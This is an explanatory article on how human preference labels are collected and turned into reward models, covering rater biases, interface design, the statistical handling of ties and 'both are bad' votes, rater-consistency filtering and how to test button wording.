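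The models differed less than the labels did, and no version was best for both tasks. Models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others. Their predictions for hate speech also agreed more closely across versions (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the raters' majority labels did (0.48 to 0.60). Training probably averaged out some of the noise in individual labels. Since the researchers ran each version only once, it's unclear how much of the disagreement between labels came from the design and how much from having different raters. Accuracy here means agreement with raters, because nobody had an independent answer key for hate speech.

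In a more recent experiment, reported in *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people went through a procedure before labelling that was designed to draw on their lived experience, and 44 did not. The first group gave higher average harm ratings (3.12 against 2.78, p = 0.029), and their labels for each item varied more. The extra variety may be unwelcome to a developer who wants a single standard, but useful to one who wants to know how different people experience harm.

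### Which answer comes first

In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Much of the gap came from slight preferences, which favoured the second answer by 18.5% to 14.8%. Raters may have favoured the answer they had just read, but the developers may also have put stronger models second more often. Second answers also got higher scores when raters judged each answer by itself, which would fit stronger models being placed second. But those raters had seen the answers in the same order, so order may have affected these scores too.

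Randomising the order of answers makes it easier to tell whether position affects people's choices. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) randomised which answer appeared on the left and found no preference for either position. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge, chose it more than 60% of the time. Human position bias in chatbot comparisons therefore seems small on average, although an even split could also occur if some raters always clicked left and others always clicked right.

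Position matters more when one answer is easier to choose. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a coding tool that shows two suggestions, one above the other. Programmers press tab to accept the top one, shift+tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing to ignore both. The developers randomised the order so that each model appeared in both places. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) kept only votes for the bottom suggestion, because some users may have accepted the top one without looking at the other.

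Randomising the order may not be enough. Suppose 100 programmers see suggestion A on top and another 100 see B on top. In each group, 80 compare the suggestions, of whom 60 prefer A and 20 prefer B, while the other 20 press tab without reading.

| Votes used | A | B | Best-fitting score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always on top | 80 | 20 | 1.39 |
| B always on top | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Both orders | 140 | 60 | 0.85 |
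| Both orders, bottom votes only | 60 | 20 | 1.10 |

Among the people who really compared the suggestions, the gap is ln(60/20), or 1.10. Randomising the order stops position from favouring either suggestion, but the careless votes still pull the gap towards zero. Keeping only bottom votes removes the careless votes and recovers the right gap, but it discards 120 of the 200 votes. This works because every careless user in the example picks the top suggestion. It would fail on a chatbot screen where some raters habitually click left and others right.

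The same dilution occurs when researchers question AI models. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) showed each pair of options in both orders and counted a tie when a model's choice changed with the order, which pulled the scores of position-sensitive models towards 50%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) notes that a model would score exactly 50%, and so seem to have no preference, if it always chose the first text.

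According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, randomising the order of answer options in a survey spreads order bias evenly but doesn't eliminate it. People tend to favour options near the top of the list when they fill in a questionnaire themselves, and the options they hear last when they answer by telephone. Pew doesn't shuffle scales such as "excellent" to "poor", because their order helps people find the right answer, but it can reverse them for half the sample.

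When answers appear side by side, reversing the strength scale can put the "B is much better" button on the left and answer B on the right, and raters will sometimes click the wrong button. Most designers would sensibly keep buttons and answers aligned, but then they can't tell whether a rater favours the left-hand answer or just the left-hand button.

### How judgments change over a session

Raters also judge comparisons in sequence, and earlier items can influence later judgments. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn) found clear signs of this in three datasets. Giving one item a label could make a rater more or less likely to give the next item the same label, and a poor item could raise or lower the next item's score.

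A rater in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported becoming more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row, and giving the next texts lower subjectivity scores. Each rater saw the texts in a different random order, which may explain some of their disagreement. Random order kept any one sequence from affecting all the scores for a text, but the previous text could still influence each rater's score.

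Comparing two answers should offer some protection against the influence of earlier items, because a bad previous item makes both answers look better. Absolute verdicts lack this protection, so after ten bad pairs, a rater may accept an answer from a pair they would have marked "both are bad" an hour earlier. Such contrasts can be large in surveys. In a 2008 Pew poll, 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country right after a question about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% of those who hadn't just answered that question.

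### What raters read before they choose

To find out what raters read, de Langis and colleagues blurred the text on the screen and had people uncover it with the mouse. They recruited 300 native English speakers to judge 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three people for each pair. Raters left an average of about 22 words unread in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly near the end.

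Skimming matters if an answer's worst mistake is in its last sentence. A rater who likes the friendly opening of an answer about the jumper might never reach the advice to use hot water. Raters who disagreed had read about the same share of the words as raters who agreed, so skimming did not seem to reduce agreement. But raters can agree on the wrong choice if they all stop reading before the same mistake.

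Raters went back to text they had already read in 54% of trials, most often to the answer they later chose. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while those who disagreed switched between the two answers more often and read more slowly. These are correlations, and a difficult pair could cause both the hesitation and the disagreement. A developer could still use these reading patterns to find close comparisons without adding a button. But the blur probably changed how people read, and some complained that it slowed them down.

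### Layouts that help raters compare

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes software meant to make long answers easier to compare. It splits each answer into short claims, fades those that seem less relevant to the question, and links similar claims across the two answers. In a test with 160 people, the software raised accuracy by 4.7% on average and by 6.4% when raters were uncertain, but each comparison took 18 seconds longer.

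"Accuracy" here means choosing the same answer as the original rater in Anthropic's data. Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with its raters, so a rater who disagrees with the original label isn't necessarily wrong. The layout also directs raters' attention, so if the software fades the warning about hot water, their labels could become more uniform but worse. The researchers who proposed the layout say it doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or coherence, which depend on the whole text.

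Another approach is to show more answers at once. InstructGPT's raters ranked all the answers to a prompt on one page, and a ranking of four answers provides six pairs. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) let people compare groups of videos of a simulated robot. Ten experts spent 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups, and their error rate, measured against the robot's known scoring rule, was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with pairs.

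Some of the extra preferences come from the same judgment. If an expert prefers a group of eight videos to a group of five, the software turns that one choice into eight pairs. In a simulation that limited each method to the same number of preferences, comparing groups picked by the software produced significantly worse robots than comparing pairs. Letting simulated users explore the videos and pick their own groups produced better robots than comparing pairs, but the difference wasn't significant. Chatbot answers would be harder to group, because people can take in eight short clips far more quickly than eight long texts.

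The experts rated the group interface as more efficient and useful, but found ordinary pairs easier. One expert who did very well with both called the group version "more cognitively demanding". Such opinions help a developer predict whether raters will tire or quit, but an earlier test at Google showed that they are a poor guide to label quality.

In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six in-house raters a new screen for judging summaries. When a rater clicked a word, the screen highlighted it everywhere in the article and the summaries. All six said the feature was useful, but one never used it, and another accounted for more than a quarter of the highlighted words. Average agreement (kappa) fell from 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one.

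The new screen may not have caused that fall. Raters had used the old one for six months, and the task had changed from picking the best of five summaries to ranking as many of the top ones as they liked. Agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. Gooding and colleagues suspect that the raters praised the feature partly because they worked for the people who had built it.

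## How ties, rejections and skips are turned into a reward model

The Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner for each comparison, so developers who collect "tie", "both are bad" or "can't tell" clicks must decide how to handle them before training. They usually drop the comparison, count it as half a win for each answer, or use a formula that gives ties their own probability. These rules can produce quite different scores from the same clicks.

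### Dropping a tie or splitting it

Paul Christiano and colleagues used two of these rules in 2017, when they trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's comparisons of short video clips. If a person marked two clips as equally good, the researchers split the label evenly between them. If the person couldn't compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out of the training data. This makes sense because only the "equally good" answer is a judgment about the clips.

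Splitting the label means setting y to 0.5 in the cross-entropy loss, which gives

loss = −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

The loss is smallest when p is 0.5, which means the two scores are equal. In the first worked example, the wine-stain answers A and B started with scores of 1.0 and 1.4. A click on A moved them to 1.30 and 1.10. With a tie and the same step size, A rises only to 1.05 and B falls only to 1.35. Once the scores are equal, further ties have no effect. Over many votes, this is the same as giving each answer half a win. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define the "no preference" label the same way.

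Chatbot developers have often dropped comparisons that raters found close. For Llama 3, Meta's raters could call an answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the developers merged the first two levels and discarded comparisons rated at the other two.

Some datasets turn ties into wins. UltraFeedback is a popular collection of answers scored by GPT-4, and a widely used version of it labels one answer in every pair as the winner. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, found that 12.1% of the pairs in that version had identical scores. In one tied pair, both answers correctly explain that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet and both scored 8.5, but the dataset labels one as preferred and the other as rejected.

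| Project | Response | Treatment in training |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Equally good | Half a win each |
| Christiano and colleagues | Can't compare | Dropped |
| Llama 3 | "Slightly better" or "marginally better" | Dropped |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Verdicts that average to zero | Published, but not used to train reward models |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | "Neither response is valid" from any rater | Removed from the dataset |
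| UltraFeedback, version with winners | Equal scores | One answer counted as the winner |

In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues coded "Neither response is valid" as −100, on a scale that otherwise runs from −3 to 3. The number is only a flag for removal. They published the pairs whose scores averaged zero, so other developers can still train on those near-ties but can't recover the rejected pairs.

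### Two formulas with room for ties

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two best-known extensions of the Bradley–Terry model to ties, which P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967 and Roger Davidson in 1970. Both use the strength of each answer, which is e raised to the power of its score, so answers A and B with scores a and b have strengths λA = eᵃ and λB = eᵇ.

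The Rao–Kupper model gives these probabilities:

P(A wins) = λA / (λA + θλB)

P(B wins) = λB / (λB + θλA)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)λAλB / [(λA + θλB)(λB + θλA)]

The number θ is at least 1 and controls how common ties are. At θ = 1 there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper reasoned that people can't perceive very small differences. In their model, a rater sees the gap between the answers with random error and calls a tie if the gap they see is smaller than ln θ.

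Davidson's model is

P(A wins) = λA / (λA + λB + 2ν√(λAλB))

P(B wins) = λB / (λA + λB + 2ν√(λAλB))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λAλB) / (λA + λB + 2ν√(λAλB))

Here ν is zero or more, and a larger ν means more ties. Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, under which the ratio of wins for A to wins for B should always equal λA/λB, so adding a "tie" button takes votes from both answers without changing that ratio. Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, so ties are most common when the answers are evenly matched.

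Suppose 30 raters choose A, 10 choose B and 25 click "tie". Under Rao–Kupper, the odds that A wins rather than ties or loses are λA/(θλB), estimated from the votes as 30 to 35. The corresponding odds for B are λB/(θλA), or 10 to 55. Dividing the first by the second cancels θ and leaves (λA/λB)² = 4.71. The score gap is half the natural logarithm of 4.71, or 0.78.

| Rule | Score gap in A's favour | How the 25 tie voters would split if they had to choose |
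|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | ln(30/10) = 1.10 | About 19 for A, 6 for B |
| Half a win each | ln(42.5/22.5) = 0.64 | 12.5 for A, 12.5 for B |
| Rao–Kupper (θ = 2.53) | 0.78 | 14.5 for A, 10.5 for B |
| Davidson (ν = 0.72) | ln(30/10) = 1.10 | About 19 for A, 6 for B |

The last column shows the assumption behind each rule. Under Rao–Kupper, raters pick a winner only when one answer seems clearly better to them, and this happens much more often for the better answer than for the worse one. The 3-to-1 split among raters who picked a winner therefore exaggerates the difference between the answers, and raters who chose a tie would split more evenly if they had to pick. Under Davidson, they would also split 3 to 1.

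The kidney study allows a rough check of these methods. From the votes of the group that could flip a coin, Rao–Kupper predicts that the less popular patient would get 18.6% of the forced votes. The actual share was 16.6%. Splitting the coin votes equally or dropping them, which gives the same prediction as Davidson's model, missed by more. But these totals combine 15 pairs of patients. On the question that left most people undecided, Rao–Kupper predicts 29% when the actual figure was 10%, because no tie formula can predict that nearly everyone will break a tie the same way.

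Davidson's model gives the same gap as dropping ties here only because ν was fitted to a single pair. A developer would normally use one ν for a whole dataset. Suppose another pair also had 30 votes for A and 10 for B, but 100 ties. With ν still at 0.72, Davidson's model would give a gap of only 0.50, while dropping the ties would again give 1.10.

The formulas also show what happens if the screen has no "tie" button. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that votes follow the Rao–Kupper model and that people who would have called a tie choose at random. If D is the true gap, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model will then learn

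D + ln[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^−D) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^−D) ]

With θ = 2.53, a true gap of 0.78 shrinks to 0.64, the same as counting each tie as half a win for each response. The shrinkage can never exceed ln[(1 + θ²)/2θ], which is 0.38 here. Liu, Ge and Zhu propose solving the equation for D during training to undo it. But a developer can't estimate θ from forced choices alone, so they have to guess it or collect some votes with a "tie" button. The correction would also increase the error if undecided raters shared a tie-breaker, because the learned gap would already be too large.

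### What training on ties has gained

Most tests since 2024 have used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began. The score is β, a constant the developer picks, times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The difference between two answers' scores then goes into the Bradley–Terry formula or one of the formulas that allow ties.

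Chen, Yang and colleagues tried both tie formulas on translation and summarising. For translation, they had a model write 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When they included the tied pairs in ordinary DPO training as if each had a real winner, the translations and summaries got worse. With either tie formula, quality was about the same as with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, but the model's behaviour changed less from the original. Developers generally want smaller changes, since a model that changes a lot may pick up unwanted habits.

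Their results also show a danger of dropping ties: a model trained only on clear pairs apparently tends to find a winner even in ties. Ordinary DPO trained this way was almost certain that one answer was better in most new tied pairs. In one comparison, it recognised 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties, while the version with the Rao–Kupper formula recognised 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties.

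No person judged any of those ties, so the study can't show whether human "tie" clicks are as useful. Guo and colleagues did train on human votes from Chatbot Arena. Their method, TODO, is DPO with the Rao–Kupper formula. They compared it with ordinary DPO on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using one training set without ties and one in which 17% of the pairs were ties. They measured how often each model predicted the human winner, and had a GPT-4 model grade its answers on the MT Bench conversations.

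| Method and training data | Correct predictions | MT Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, no ties | 77.5% | 5.50 |
| Ordinary DPO, 17% ties | 76.3% | 5.71 |
| TODO, no ties | 76.8% | 5.52 |
| TODO, 17% ties | 78.5% | 5.83 |

TODO with ties did best on both measures, but the improvement is small. Its lead of one percentage point over ordinary DPO without ties is about the size of chance variation on a test of 1,500 pairs, which is the size of the paper's other test set. The lead also depends on the threshold, ln θ, which is 0.1 in the table. Accuracy was 77.9% at 0.5 and 76.4% at 0.8. Ordinary DPO's MT Bench score also rose when the data included ties, even though it had to treat one answer in each tied pair as the winner. TODO's formula therefore can't account for all of the improvement on that measure.

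Liu, Ge and Zhu had two AI models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, label ties in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each model judged the results of training on the other's labels. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. The version of DPO with a tie formula beat ordinary DPO more often as the share of ties in the training data grew, and did best when every pair was a tie. Because ordinary DPO was trained to prefer one response in every tied pair, this result shows that treating ties as wins is harmful, but not that using ties is better than dropping them. The researchers also left ties out when they calculated these win rates.

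The strongest results for the simple 0.5 target come from Liu, Pan and colleagues, who trained two small reward models on labels generated by a larger one. When the labels could include ties, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% to 80.2% for one model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the other. In a second experiment, they kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and replaced some of the clear preferences with ties. When three-quarters of the pairs were ties, accuracy stayed within about two points of its level without ties. When every pair was a tie, both models failed, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

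The method assumes that adding a "tie" button leaves the average label unchanged. If 80% of people prefer A when they must choose, then with a "tie" button 60% might choose A and 40% might call a tie, which also averages 0.8 when a tie counts as half. The generated labels were designed to meet this condition, but the people in the kidney study didn't meet it. Counting each of their coin votes as half a vote for each patient overstated support for the less popular patient. The gains therefore show how useful ties could be if people used the button as the method assumes.

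Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that the Rao–Kupper formula is unnecessary, since a reward model only has to guide training and needn't predict how often people will declare a tie. The 0.5 target also has no extra constant to tune and extends easily to finer scales. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer, so that the label can go into the loss as 0.75. That would give the words a definite value, but raters would have to estimate public opinion instead of reporting their own preference.

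### When "both are bad" becomes a tie

All these rules were designed for answers that are about equally good, but developers can also apply them to other clicks. In the invented example with 100 raters, 65 cast the votes shown above, 20 found both answers unacceptable and 15 couldn't judge. The score gap depends on how many of the 35 in the last two groups the developer counts as ties.

| Clicks counted as ties | Drop ties | Half a win each | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
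|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 "equally good" | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| Those and 20 "both are bad" | 1.10 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Those and 15 "can't tell" | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1.10 |

Counting "can't tell" as a tie is hard to justify, because a rater who doesn't know which of two drug doses is safe has given no evidence that they are equally safe. The zero rating in *Beyond Binary Preferences* nevertheless covers both answers. A developer could record ties and "can't tell" separately and drop only the "can't tell" pairs, as Christiano and colleagues did with clips that people couldn't compare. A skip normally has the same effect as dropping the pair, because it leaves no label to train on.

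"Both are bad" causes a deeper problem, which none of the rules in the table can solve. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a simple reward model that scores an answer by adding up its weighted features. When it compares two answers, it uses only the features on which they differ. If both answers recommend washing a wool jumper in hot water, that feature cancels out and the comparison can't change its weight, whether the rater clicks A, B or "tie". The model therefore can't learn about the shared mistake from that pair, even if that mistake is why the rater rejected both answers.

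A tie also doesn't push both scores down, because the formula uses only the difference between them. If two terrible answers each have a score of 5, those scores already fit a tie perfectly.

This can do harm even though fine-tuning also compares answers to the same prompt, and raising all their scores equally doesn't change which one wins. The problem is that fine-tuning will produce answers that no rater saw. Suppose the model later writes an answer C that recommends cold water. A tie between A and B gives no information about how either compares with C, while rejecting both suggests that C could well be better. The reward model might learn from other comparisons that hot water is bad for wool, but only if at least one of the answers doesn't recommend it. Such pairs will be rare if the language model nearly always makes this mistake.

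The missing information also matters if the developer wants the chatbot to say "I don't know" when all its candidate answers are poor. The developer then needs to set a minimum acceptable score, but a reward model trained only on score differences has no fixed reference point for setting one.

### Keeping the absolute verdict

The imaginary "bad" model that Frick and colleagues add to Chatbot Arena's ratings provides such a fixed point, with a score of zero and therefore a strength of 1. Their extension of the Rao–Kupper model uses these probabilities, with ties taking what is left:

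P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + λA + λB)

P(A wins) = λA / (λA + θλB + 1)

P(B wins) = λB / (λB + θλA + 1)

If 30 raters choose A, 10 choose B, 25 call a tie and 20 click "both are bad", the best-fitting scores are 0.80 for A and 0.02 for B. If 60 raters click "both are bad" and the other votes stay the same, the scores fall to −0.30 and −1.07. The gap is 0.78 both times, the same as the ordinary Rao–Kupper model gives without the "both are bad" votes. Those votes only move the two scores up or down together, and counting them as ties loses this information about the scores' shared level.

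Frick and colleagues used the formula to score whole chatbots on each kind of prompt, then sent each prompt to the highest-scoring one. In January 2025 this system ranked first on Chatbot Arena with 1,389 points, compared with 1,364 for the best single model it could choose from. This result doesn't show how useful the "both are bad" votes were, because choosing a different model for each prompt could also have raised the score. A reward model could use the same formula to score individual answers.

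The formula still can't record which of two bad answers is worse. A developer who wants to know that can ask raters both which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable. The second question adds another part to the loss. If s is an answer's score and t is the acceptance threshold, the probability that a rater accepts the answer could be

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − t))

The loss for this label is −ln q if the rater accepts the answer and −ln(1 − q) if they don't. Suppose both answers about the jumper have a score of 2, the threshold is 0, and a rater finds both unacceptable. With a step size of 0.5, both scores fall to 1.56. A tie would have left them at 2. The rater's label for which answer is better can still move the scores apart, so one rater can train the model to score both answers as bad and A as less bad.

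Josef Dai and colleagues did something similar for safety in 2023. As Liu, Ge and Zhu note, they trained a separate "cost model" for harm alongside a reward model for helpfulness. They trained the cost model on comparisons of which answer was more harmful and on labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe. The safety labels made zero on the cost model's scale the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Separate models also suit cases where the qualities that make an answer acceptable differ from those that make people prefer it. People may find a rude answer with the right drug dose acceptable but still dislike it, and a single score would blend the two judgments.

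Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model on single answers marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. It makes the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely. A developer could turn a "both are bad" click into two "bad" labels, and a "both are good" click into two "good" ones. A click on answer A is harder to convert, since A might only be the better of two bad answers.

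Guo and colleagues found that KTO predicted the human winner in 74.8% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, compared with 77.5% for ordinary DPO without ties. But the data were comparisons, so the researchers presumably had to label winners as good and losers as bad. That would mark a decent answer as bad whenever it lost to an excellent one. It would turn a relative judgment into an absolute one, whereas counting "both are bad" as a tie does the reverse. KTO might do better with labels from raters who judged each answer by itself.

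## How to test whether wording is changing the answers

All the formulas for ties assume that raters use each button as labeled. A developer can check this by looking for contradictions in its existing preference labels, or by changing the wording for some raters and comparing the results. Ghafouri and colleagues found many contradictions in two public datasets, but it is hard to tell what caused them without an experiment.

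### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types, according to how much each reveals about what the rater values.

| Type | What happened | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but answered anyway | Wildly different scores for the same trivial exchange | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out | A different verdict when the same content is worded differently | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
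| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the task or the scale | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | The same verdict across repeats and rewordings | Use for training |

Researchers have proposed asking for the same judgment more than once to find out what lies behind a rater's answer. Repeating an item in a later session can expose non-attitudes, and rewording it can expose constructed preferences. Swapping the positions of the two answers can catch raters who save effort by favouring one position. Asking about the same value in several items can show whether a rater's position on it is coherent. With two buttons, a rater who picks at random will repeat their earlier choice about half the time. On a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues treat scores within 15 points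 of each other as consistent.

A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass all these tests. To find that misreading, a developer has to interview raters or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

### Contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms

In PRISM, people talk to chatbots and score the replies. For the *PluriHarms* dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

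Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36%). In a wider pool of PRISM pairs, reported in an appendix, the figure was 55%. Not all of these are contradictions, because in about half of the 136 PRISM cases the chatbot had given a different reply, which is a good reason to give a different score.

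In the remaining 44 cases, the same person gave different scores to an identical reply from the same model. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

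These 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also classified them partly by whether they thought anybody could have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like were classified as non-attitudes.

In PluriHarms, they examined three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words.

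| Request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Only the reactor prompts seem to show wording shifting scores in one direction, and even those differ slightly in substance. For the app, many people changed their scores a lot, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so we can't tell how many would have changed their scores without any rewording.

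Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people and varied the question itself, for example from "How much do you like this answer?" to "How much do you prefer this response?" This is close to what a developer would want to know about a rating screen, but they report results for only two pairs of reworded harm prompts. One of those pairs produced a significant shift.

### Who gets filtered out

The paper's best-known figures, 18.6% of majority harm labels flipped and a 13.2-point change in ratings, come from a different measure, the inconsistency ratio. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation expected among the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores were no more alike within a theme than across the whole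 dataset.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by 6.6 points, half that gap, though the paper's abstract describes the full 13.2 points as the shift caused by filtering.

The 18.6% also seems to combine two results. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The total is 28, or 18.7%. A developer who kept only the consistent half would see 17 changes, or 11.3%. A random split would probably also change the verdict for some borderline prompts, but the paper doesn't report how many.

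A careful rater can also have a high ratio. Suppose two people score five prompts about drugs, ranging from harmless to dangerous requests. The first disapproves of the whole subject and gives 80, 85, 90, 85 and 80. The second looks at what each prompt asks for and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variances are 17.5 and 1,000. If random groups of each person's scores have a variance of 1,000, the ratios are 0.02 and 1. A filter that removes raters with high ratios would keep the first person and drop the second, who read more carefully.

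This might help explain why the "consistent" raters saw more harm. Filtering by the ratio would remove many of the more permissive raters, and the data don't show whether they rated carelessly or just held unusual views. The filter probably wouldn't remove one demographic group in particular, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted the ratio. But Li and colleagues found that such traits do predict harm scores. For instance, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher scores, and more educated people gave lower ones. Li and colleagues therefore treat disagreement as information about people's values.

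Filtering on repeated items is fairer, because someone with an unusual but real view should give the same answer next week. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether any such filter produces a better reward model. The conference lists their paper under a different title and with a milder abstract. In that abstract they ask whether developers may be modelling noise as signal, while in the full paper they assert that much of current practice does.

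### Do changeable choices still carry information?

A choice that depends on the context can still be useful. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of the contexts in which they are asked, one could treat that as a weak preference for A and train on it with a score gap of ln 3, or 1.10. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they argue that the percentage alone doesn't distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from a reaction to wording or order that the model shouldn't learn.

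Suppose one rater picks A 75% of the time, whichever question is asked. Another always picks A when asked which answer is "more helpful", but picks at random when asked "which do you prefer?" If a developer uses the two questions equally often, both raters pick A 75% of the time overall. Dropping one question would change only the second rater's labels. The developer can only discover this by recording which question was shown for each choice.

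Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model, such as one that estimates how noisy each rater and item is, would not resolve the inconsistency, because different types of response need different remedies. Researchers should drop non-attitudes, but improve the screen when raters misread the scale. They add that the inconsistency in PluriHarms leaned towards permissive judgments, which ordinary noise models don't account for. The argument about remedies is more convincing, because the lean may come partly from how they measured inconsistency.

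### A split-ballot test of one button

To find out whether a label affects people's answers, a developer has to change only the label, for example from "Both are bad" to "I don't like either".

1. **Decide what to measure before starting.** Otherwise it is tempting to report whichever of a dozen comparisons comes out significant.
2. **Save a set of prompts and answers, and use it for both labels.** It should include good pairs, bad pairs and close calls, because a label may matter for only some of them.
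3. **Assign each rater to one label at random.** A rater who sees both labels may guess what the test is about.
4. **Keep the rest of the screen the same.** This includes the question, instructions, pay, and position and colour of the button. The order of answers and pairs should be random in both groups.
5. **Run both versions at the same time.** Verdicts can drift from month to month, as they did on Chatbot Arena, so testing one label in June and the other in July could create a difference by itself.
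6. **Count everyone assigned to each label, including people who quit or skip.** If one label annoys raters so much that they leave, that is also a result.

The developer can then compare three things, the simplest being the share of votes for each button. This shows whether the new label attracts more clicks and whether "tie", A or B loses votes to it.

The next step is to compare how the answers rank under each label. If A beats B by 60 to 40 among people who pick a winner under one label, it should do about the same under the other. The label also affects who picks a winner, so a difference doesn't prove that it changed anyone's opinion of A and B. Asking everyone in both groups afterward which answer is better would help separate these two effects.

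The last comparison is between reward models, each trained on one group's labels and all tested on the same new pairs. Accuracy, or how often a model picks the right answer, is a poor measure by itself. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the winner and loser in some of Anthropic's early data before training. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average score gap between better and worse answers halved when about 16% of a small model's training labels were wrong, or about 33% of a larger model's. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Since an extra button probably affects close calls more than obvious ones, a test should compare score gaps as well as accuracy.

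Two reward models trained on raters who saw different labels will differ somewhat even if the label has no effect, because they learn from different people. The developer can estimate how much by randomly splitting the raters who saw one label into two halves and training a model on each. A difference between labels suggests that the label matters only if it is clearly larger than the difference between these two models, with all the models trained on the same amount of data.

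### How many votes it takes

"Both are bad" made up about 17% of votes in the Arena study by Chen and colleagues. Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise from 17% to 20%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The standard formula for the number of votes per label is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.03² ≈ 2,620

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more votes, about 22,600 per label for a rise from 17% to 18%.

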